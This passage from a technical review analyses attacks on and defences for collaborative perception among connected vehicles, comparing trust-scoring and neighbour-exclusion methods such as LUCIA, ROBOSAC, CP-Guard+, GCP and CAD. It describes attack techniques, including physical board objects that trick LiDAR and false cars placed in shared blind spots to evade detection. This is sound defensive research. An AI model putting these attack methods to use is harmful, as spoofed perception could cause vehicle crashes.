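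The published description of the third stage also conflicts with this explanation. In that description, PoseGuard normalises all pieces to the same length before comparing them, which would undo the effect of multiplying a whole piece by 2. Elsewhere, the paper describes a comparison of raw features, which fits the results better.

These detection rates come from the third stage alone. In the complete system, the second stage could accept an attack first. A slightly shifted false box still overlaps heavily with the true one, so a lenient threshold would accept the object without examining its features.

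The third stage detected between 58% and 84% of attacks on OPV2V, and about half on V2X-Real, when the attacks moved a car by at most 0.5 metres per frame over several frames. PoseGuard raised an alarm in all 22 closed-loop driving simulations, but these had only one neighbour, so it didn't have to work out which neighbour was responsible.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao varied the strength of the scaling and the size of the correction, but did not optimise an attack against PoseGuard's anomaly score. They describe the defence as reducing the attack's success, not guaranteeing safety. PoseGuard only raises an alarm and leaves recovery to other methods. A designer could use the alarm to lower a vehicle's attention weight only around the suspicious object, which would preserve the rest of its map. But the designer would first need to identify the vehicle at fault, and a large distance between two pieces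 does not show which one is false.

### Honest vehicles with low trust

LUCIA gives each vehicle a single trust score, which causes harm even when nobody attacks. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often LUCIA gave a randomly chosen honest vehicle a trust score below 0.1. Without any attack, this happened in 31.7% of frames on AttFusion and 36.6% on Where2comm. On the real-world V2X-Real recordings, the figures were about 30% for both.

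The formula may explain why these figures are near one third. When the distances are large, the softmax assigns almost all the distrust to whichever vehicle is furthest from the rest, even if the difference has a harmless cause. In a group of three, a randomly chosen vehicle would be that outlier about a third of the time.

LUCIA substantially reduced accuracy on OPV2V scenes without an attack. AP fell from 0.886 with normal fusion to 0.808 with LUCIA for AttFusion, and from 0.847 to 0.786 for Where2comm. Permanently excluding one honest vehicle would have lowered AP to 0.780 and 0.752, respectively, so the loss with LUCIA was 64% to 73% as large. These tests used LUCIA without pooling, which makes it more sensitive than in the original experiments. Wang and colleagues' result tables include LUCIA only under attack, so they can't be used to determine its accuracy loss without an attack at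 the original setting.

An attacker can increase this false distrust without compromising any vehicle. In an attack called TrustFlip, Liu and colleagues designed physical objects that some vehicles detect and others miss. One consists of two parallel boards with a gap between them. Laser pulses from a vehicle directly behind pass through the gap, while vehicles to the side detect something shaped like a car. The vehicle behind reports the empty road its sensor detects, which contradicts the other vehicles' reports. For attacks on LUCIA, Liu and colleagues optimised the object's shape directly against the distances LUCIA uses to compute trust.

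On Where2comm, the vehicle behind the boards had a trust score below 0.1 in 57.5% of frames, up from 36.6% without them. On AttFusion, the share rose only from 31.7% to 39.1%. Where2comm was probably more vulnerable because its vehicles send few background cells, so a difference around one object makes up more of the comparison.

As a partial remedy, Liu and colleagues had each vehicle check its own features and mark doubtful cells, which LUCIA then left out of the trust calculation. Without an attack, this reduced the share of low-trust frames to 9.4% on AttFusion and 10.9% on Where2comm, and raised AP by about 2 percentage points. With the boards present on Where2comm, the share fell from 57.5% to 10.3%. A compromised vehicle could avoid losing trust by marking the cells it has altered. The ego vehicle would then exclude those cells from fusion, so the false features would do no harm, but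 it could still lose true evidence about that part of the road.

More pooling also made LUCIA harder to turn against honest vehicles, but it averaged away local differences that could reveal an attack. Those differences were unreliable evidence even without pooling. When Liu and colleagues removed an object from one vehicle's LiDAR data, that vehicle's trust score barely changed, and ordinary changes in viewpoint could alter the features around an object about as much as removing it did.

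## Detecting and excluding vehicles before fusion

LUCIA and GLST keep a distrusted vehicle in the fusion step and reduce its weight. The ego vehicle can instead test its neighbours first and fuse only the feature maps of those that pass. A vehicle that fails contributes nothing, whether the fusion rule uses attention, an average or a maximum, but the protection depends on how well the test identifies compromised vehicles.

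### Random groups in ROBOSAC

ROBOSAC adapts RANSAC, a standard method for fitting a model to data that contains outliers. The ego vehicle first detects objects using only its own sensors. It then picks s neighbours at random, fuses their feature maps with its own, and compares the resulting bounding boxes with its original ones. If the two sets overlap enough, it keeps the fused result. Otherwise it draws another group, and after N failed tries it uses its original detections.

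Let η be the share of neighbours that are compromised. *Among Us* puts the chance that a group contains none of them at (1 − η)^s. To find at least one clean group with probability p, the ego vehicle then needs

N = ln(1 − p) / ln( 1 − (1 − η)^s )

tries, rounded up. This formula treats the draws within a group as independent, as if the ego vehicle could pick the same neighbour twice. With five neighbours, one of them compromised, the formula gives a group of four a 41% chance of being clean. The true chance is 20%, because only one of the five possible groups leaves out the compromised vehicle.

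The table gives the tries needed for 99% certainty with five neighbours. The last three columns apply when the ego vehicle is meant to keep every honest neighbour.

| Compromised neighbours | Tries to find one honest neighbour | Tries to find all, published formula | Tries to find all, exact chance | Average tries measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 21 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 19 | 44 | 10.4 |
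| 3 | 10 | 27 | 44 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 4.7 |

The exact probabilities predict averages of 5, 10, 10 and 5 tries, close to the measured averages. They also explain why nine tries found all four honest neighbours in only 89% of frames, rather than the 99% predicted by the formula.

Random sampling is wasteful with only five neighbours. They form only five groups of four, so the ego vehicle could test every group in five tries. Checking each neighbour separately would also take five tries.

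Each fused check took 27 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, and detection from the ego vehicle's sensors alone took 17. At ten frames per second, that leaves time for three checks. With three checks, one compromised neighbour and a target of three honest ones, ROBOSAC succeeded in 77% of frames and reached an AP of 0.748. With seven checks, it succeeded in every frame and AP rose to 0.773. AP was 0.635 for the ego vehicle alone and 0.397 when it fused everything with no defence, so falling back on its own detections was much safer.

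The ego vehicle also has to know η. If it doesn't know η, it can start by trusting every neighbour and try a smaller group after each failure. This took about 8 tries in total with one compromised neighbour and 38 with three, spread over the first few frames. When the same neighbours stay in range, the ego vehicle can reuse its earlier result about which ones to trust, which raised the speed from 14 to 37 frames per second.

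### Why the ego vehicle's own detections are a weak reference

ROBOSAC relies on an attack visibly disrupting the detections, as the broad attacks in its tests did, but an attack on one object may not. One way to measure agreement between the ego vehicle's own detections and the fused detections is to divide the number of cars on both lists by the number on at least one. If the ego vehicle detects 8 cars alone and its honest neighbours add 4 more, the agreement is 8/12, or about 0.67.

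| Fused result | Agreement with the ego vehicle's own list |
|---|---|
| No attack | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Attack invents a car | 8/13 = 0.62 |
| Attack hides a car that the ego vehicle sees | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Attack hides a car that only neighbours see | 8/11 = 0.73 |

When an attacker hides a car outside the ego vehicle's view, the fused result matches the ego vehicle's own list more closely than the honest result does. A threshold of 0.65 would accept the honest result here and reject the other two attacks, but the number of cars that only neighbours can see changes with the scene. If the neighbours added 7 cars instead of 4, an honest result would score 8/15 = 0.53. A threshold low enough to accept that result would also accept every attack in the table. This helps explain why ROBOSAC rarely recovered objects hidden by SOMBRA.

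### Halving the group in CP-Guard and CP-uniGuard

CP-Guard replaces random sampling with repeated halving, and *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from maps of the road surface to object detection. The ego vehicle splits its neighbours into two groups and fuses each group's features with its own. It accepts a whole group if the fused result agrees with its own detections. Otherwise it keeps splitting the group until it has isolated the vehicles that cause the disagreement. The ego vehicle doesn't need to know how many neighbours are compromised.

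Halving saves the most checks when the group is large and attackers are rare. With 49 neighbours and one attacker, the ego vehicle needs at most 12 checks instead of 49. With five neighbours, halving took an average of 4.8 checks with one attacker and 8.0 with four, while checking each neighbour separately always takes five. In timing tests, halving took 1.7 seconds to clear a group of five, slightly longer than one-by-one checking and far too long for a 100-millisecond frame.

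The consistency score pairs each of the ego vehicle's own boxes with the best match in the fused result. It falls if a box moves, loses confidence or disappears. Extra boxes in the fused result don't affect the score as Hu and colleagues define it. A single attacker could therefore add a false car on empty road without lowering the score, provided the ego vehicle's boxes stay in place. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a narrower version of this problem, in which several attackers agree on a false object in the ego vehicle's blind spot.

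CP-uniGuard also adjusts its threshold while the vehicle drives, using recent scores from groups it accepted and groups it rejected. In tests, the threshold settled near 0.4 from any starting value. The published guarantee of its error rates doesn't hold, because the proof assumes that most honest groups exceed a score that most of them actually stay below. The paper also claims a second guarantee that keeps the chance of error near 2% with 100 vehicles and ten attackers, but its formula yields 70%.

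CP-uniGuard's measured results are better than the theory. On the simulated dataset V2X-Sim, it reached an AP of 0.804 under a standard gradient attack, compared with 0.779 for ROBOSAC. The ROBOSAC figure matches the one in *Among Us*, where ROBOSAC stopped after finding three honest neighbours, so some of the difference may come from ROBOSAC using fewer partners.

On DAIR-V2X, which was recorded on real roads, CP-uniGuard scored 0.583 under attack and ROBOSAC scored 0.422. Undefended fusion scored 0.594 without an attack. DAIR-V2X normally pairs one vehicle with one roadside unit, so excluding the attacker leaves the vehicle with only its own sensors. If this test used that pairing, the small gap between 0.583 and 0.594 would mean that sharing added little.

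### Testing features: MADE and CP-Guard+

MADE, by Yangheng Zhao and colleagues, checks neighbours one at a time with two statistics. A match loss measures how well a neighbour's detections match the ego vehicle's. A reconstruction loss can reveal unusual data, because a network trained to reproduce normal data usually makes larger errors on it. The number of checks is proportional to the number of neighbours.

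In *CP-Guard+*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025) check neighbours without producing trial detections. The ego vehicle subtracts each neighbour's aligned feature map from its own and passes the difference to a classifier, which labels the neighbour honest or malicious. They trained the classifier on examples from 9,000 simulated frames with five types of perturbation, including random noise. An extra training objective groups honest examples together and separates them from malicious ones.

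The classifier caught 97.4% of malicious maps at a budget of 0.25 and 82.1% at 0.1. At 0.25, it wrongly flagged 0.09% of honest maps. At 0.1, the detection rate for a simple one-step gradient attack fell from 56.8% to 28.6% when that attack was left out of the training data. The results for left-out attacks at 0.25 are unreliable because the rows repeat those from ordinary training and do not match the average printed with them.

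The table compares the three defences on V2X-Sim with one attacker and a budget of 0.25. Results are averaged over three attacks. Without an attack, AP was 0.799 at an overlap of 0.5.

| Defence | AP at overlap 0.5 | AP at overlap 0.7 | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.252 | 0.236 | |
| ROBOSAC | 0.622 | 0.429 | 21 |
| MADE | 0.653 | 0.455 | 57 |
| CP-Guard+ | 0.719 | 0.699 | 70 |

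AP at an overlap of 0.5 is probably the fairer comparison. The stricter overlap lowered ROBOSAC's AP by only about 0.02 in *Among Us* but by 0.19 here, which suggests that the two older defences ran under less favourable conditions.

CP-Guard+ also lost accuracy as attacks grew stronger. Its average AP fell to 0.657 at a perturbation budget of 0.5, although its classifier detected every attacker at that budget in a separate test. If it had also excluded every attacker when AP was measured, the size of the perturbation would not have affected accuracy. Hu and colleagues did not test an attacker that optimises its features to fool the classifier.

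As in other comparisons with the ego vehicle, useful information about objects it cannot see also appears as a difference. The low false-alarm rate shows that the classifier learned to tolerate such differences in one simulator, but it may not tolerate them on unfamiliar roads.

### Testing movement over time: GCP

An object that appears from nowhere or moves implausibly can look normal in a single frame. *GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks recent motion as well as the current frame. In the current frame, it compares detections with and without a neighbour's input, taking into account the ego vehicle's confidence in each area. Where that confidence is low, it examines how detected objects have moved over earlier frames. A recurrent network tries to reconstruct this motion, and a large error suggests that the motion is unnatural.

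GCP combines the two results with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false accusations when many tests run at once. On V2X-Sim, its AP was up to 34.69% higher than that of earlier defences under an attack that targets the ego vehicle's blind areas, and 5% to 8% higher under other attacks.

The time check needs a history of messages from each neighbour, so it has little data to use when a vehicle has just come into range or has changed its identifier for privacy.

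### Dropping the assumption that the ego vehicle is right

All these defences treat the ego vehicle's own perception as the reference. If an attacker shines false pulses into the ego vehicle's LiDAR, or dirt blocks the sensor, the vehicle may exclude honest neighbours because their data conflict with its own. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the previous frame as the reference and treats the ego vehicle's features as no more trustworthy than any other vehicle's.

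The method relies on scenes changing little between frames. It measures similarity by dividing the number of objects found in both frames by the number found in either. In simulation, similarity was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely above 0.3 under attack, so the threshold is 0.35. When similarity drops below the threshold, the ego vehicle splits all participants, including itself, into two groups and compares each group's detections with the last reliable frame.

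Suppose N rounds of checks have taken place among n vehicles, and vehicle i's group has passed β_i times. The estimated number of compromised vehicles is

m = log₂( nN / (β_1 + … + β_n) )

If a coin toss decides whether each vehicle joins a group, the group avoids all k compromised vehicles with probability 1/2^k. With five vehicles, eight rounds and ten passes in total, the estimate of k is m = log₂(40/10) = 2.

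The ego vehicle rounds its estimate m down and puts that many of the most suspicious vehicles in one group and the rest in another. If m is too low, a compromised vehicle remains in the second group, both groups fail, and m rises. If m is high enough, the second group passes and m falls. A Bayesian update gives each vehicle a probability of being honest, based on its previous probability and its long-run share of passed checks. A vehicle whose groups have never passed has a probability of zero and is excluded from fusion.

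With five vehicles, this method averaged 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC and 6.7 for CP-Guard's halving method. At the 27 milliseconds per check measured for ROBOSAC, 2.5 checks would take about 68 milliseconds. The method found every compromised vehicle within about four frames on average. With two attackers, it also wrongly excluded an honest vehicle in 6% of cases.

On V2VNet with two attackers, the defense raised AP under a standard gradient attack from 0.170 to 0.689. AP was 0.807 without an attack and 0.564 for a single vehicle. Larger groups took much longer to settle, about 100 frames for 15 vehicles and up to 500 for 20. During that time, the defense can keep attackers excluded, but it can also exclude honest vehicles whose groups have not yet passed.

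Yu and colleagues still assume that the first frame is correct and that at least one vehicle is honest. Their estimate also depends on every compromised vehicle failing the checks, but a vehicle carrying out a targeted attack can pass them. If ten cars were visible in the previous frame and nothing else changed, an attacker could hide six of them and the similarity would still be 0.4.

Yu and colleagues argue that an attack that keeps similarity high has little effect on perception, but one missing car directly ahead is enough to cause a crash. Because the reference is updated as the vehicle drives, an attack that moves a car slightly in each frame could also become part of it. The tests covered several fusion methods but not AttFusion, and they used only broad attacks.

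### Attacks in places nobody can check

Pretend Benign (Lin et al., ICCV 2025) exploits this reliance on the ego vehicle's view by placing errors where that vehicle sees poorly. In tests by He and colleagues, ROBOSAC recovered much less accuracy against one such attacker than against two, perhaps because two attackers together disturbed more of what the ego vehicle could see.

In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from the ego vehicle's blind spots to those of the whole group. Their attack uses previously shared data to predict where and when the honest vehicles will be least able to contradict a false object. They tested it on AttFusion against four defenses, ROBOSAC, CP-Guard, GCP and CAD.

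Zhang and colleagues published the CAD defence alongside their 2023 attacks. In CAD, vehicles exchange maps that mark each patch of road as free, occupied or unknown, and the receiver looks for contradictions. The table shows the share of attacks that each defence identified and neutralised.

| Attack | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | GCP | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad attack by Tu and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
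| Blind-area attack from the GCP study | 23.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% | 90.5% |
| Earlier targeted attack, inventing a car | 12.0% | 18.1% | 12.2% | 83.5% |
| Earlier targeted attack, hiding a car | 14.2% | 21.4% | 15.0% | 90.1% |
| Mutual view attack, inventing a car | 14.8% | 17.2% | 13.0% | 32.0% |
| Mutual view attack, hiding a car | 12.2% | 21.3% | 14.2% | 78.2% |

Tao and colleagues say that their attack reduces defence success by up to 62%. That figure is the relative fall in CAD's success rate, from 83.5% to 32.0%, when the attacker invents a car. The other three defences' success rates hardly changed, because they already missed about four in five targeted attacks. These three defences had perfect results against the broad attack, so testing a defence only on attacks that disrupt the whole scene can be misleading.

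CAD does better on earlier attacks because an honest vehicle's map can show free ground where the attacker reports a false car. But the attacker also sees the exchanged maps, so it can place a false car in an area that every honest vehicle marks as unknown, where none of them can contradict it. Hiding a real car is harder because the attacker cannot choose where that car is.

Adding honest vehicles reduced these shared blind spots, but only slowly. CAD caught 15% of invented cars with one honest vehicle, 32% with two and 36% with three. The fusion rule made almost no difference. CAD caught 32.0% on AttFusion, 33.1% on Where2comm and 32.2% on V2VNet, which doesn't use attention.

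When the attacker maintained an invented car for three more frames, detection rose from 32% to 63% for CAD and from 13% to 42% for GCP. This result supports checking motion over time, although many attacks still succeeded.

Tao and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the shared maps or sharing them less predictably. When the attacker's estimate of the maps was wrong in 30% of places, CAD's detection rate rose to 52%. Adding noise would also make the maps less useful to honest vehicles.

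### Exclusion compared with a lower weight

If the detector correctly identifies the compromised vehicle, excluding it removes its influence completely. The fused vector becomes m, the weighted average of the other vehicles' vectors, no matter how large the values in the excluded message were. Exclusion also works for V2VAM, where trust scores are less effective because the model takes a maximum across vehicles.

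If the ego vehicle wrongly excludes an honest neighbour, it loses everything that neighbour can see. In the *Among Us* results, AP was 0.813 with five honest neighbours and 0.780 with three, so losing each one lowered AP by about 0.017. Keeping one compromised neighbour lowered AP by about 0.4. By this rough estimate, the ego vehicle should exclude a neighbour when the chance that it is compromised exceeds about 4%.

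That calculation doesn't always apply. In the smaller groups of OPV2V, losing one honest vehicle lowered AttFusion's AP by about 0.1. AP also barely reflects the worst case, in which the excluded vehicle was the only one that could see a pedestrian. Giving that vehicle a lower weight instead of excluding it would preserve some of that evidence.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how long the exclusion lasts. In tests by Tao and colleagues, ROBOSAC wrongly flagged up to 1.9% of honest messages when it checked single frames. A one-frame exclusion does little harm. But if exclusions last and errors are independent, an honest neighbour has about an 85% chance of being excluded within 100 frames, or ten seconds, at that rate. Requiring several failures before a lasting exclusion would reduce this risk but give a real attacker more time.

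An attacker can also aim to stay just inside a cut-off, where its vehicle keeps its full influence, including any attention weight it can gain. A trust score, by contrast, can fall gradually as the vehicle's features become more unusual. The ego vehicle could therefore exclude vehicles that clearly fail the test and still cap the weight of those that pass. Excluding only the suspicious part of a map would keep more of the reliable evidence, but the test would then have to locate the error as well as identify the vehicle that sent it.
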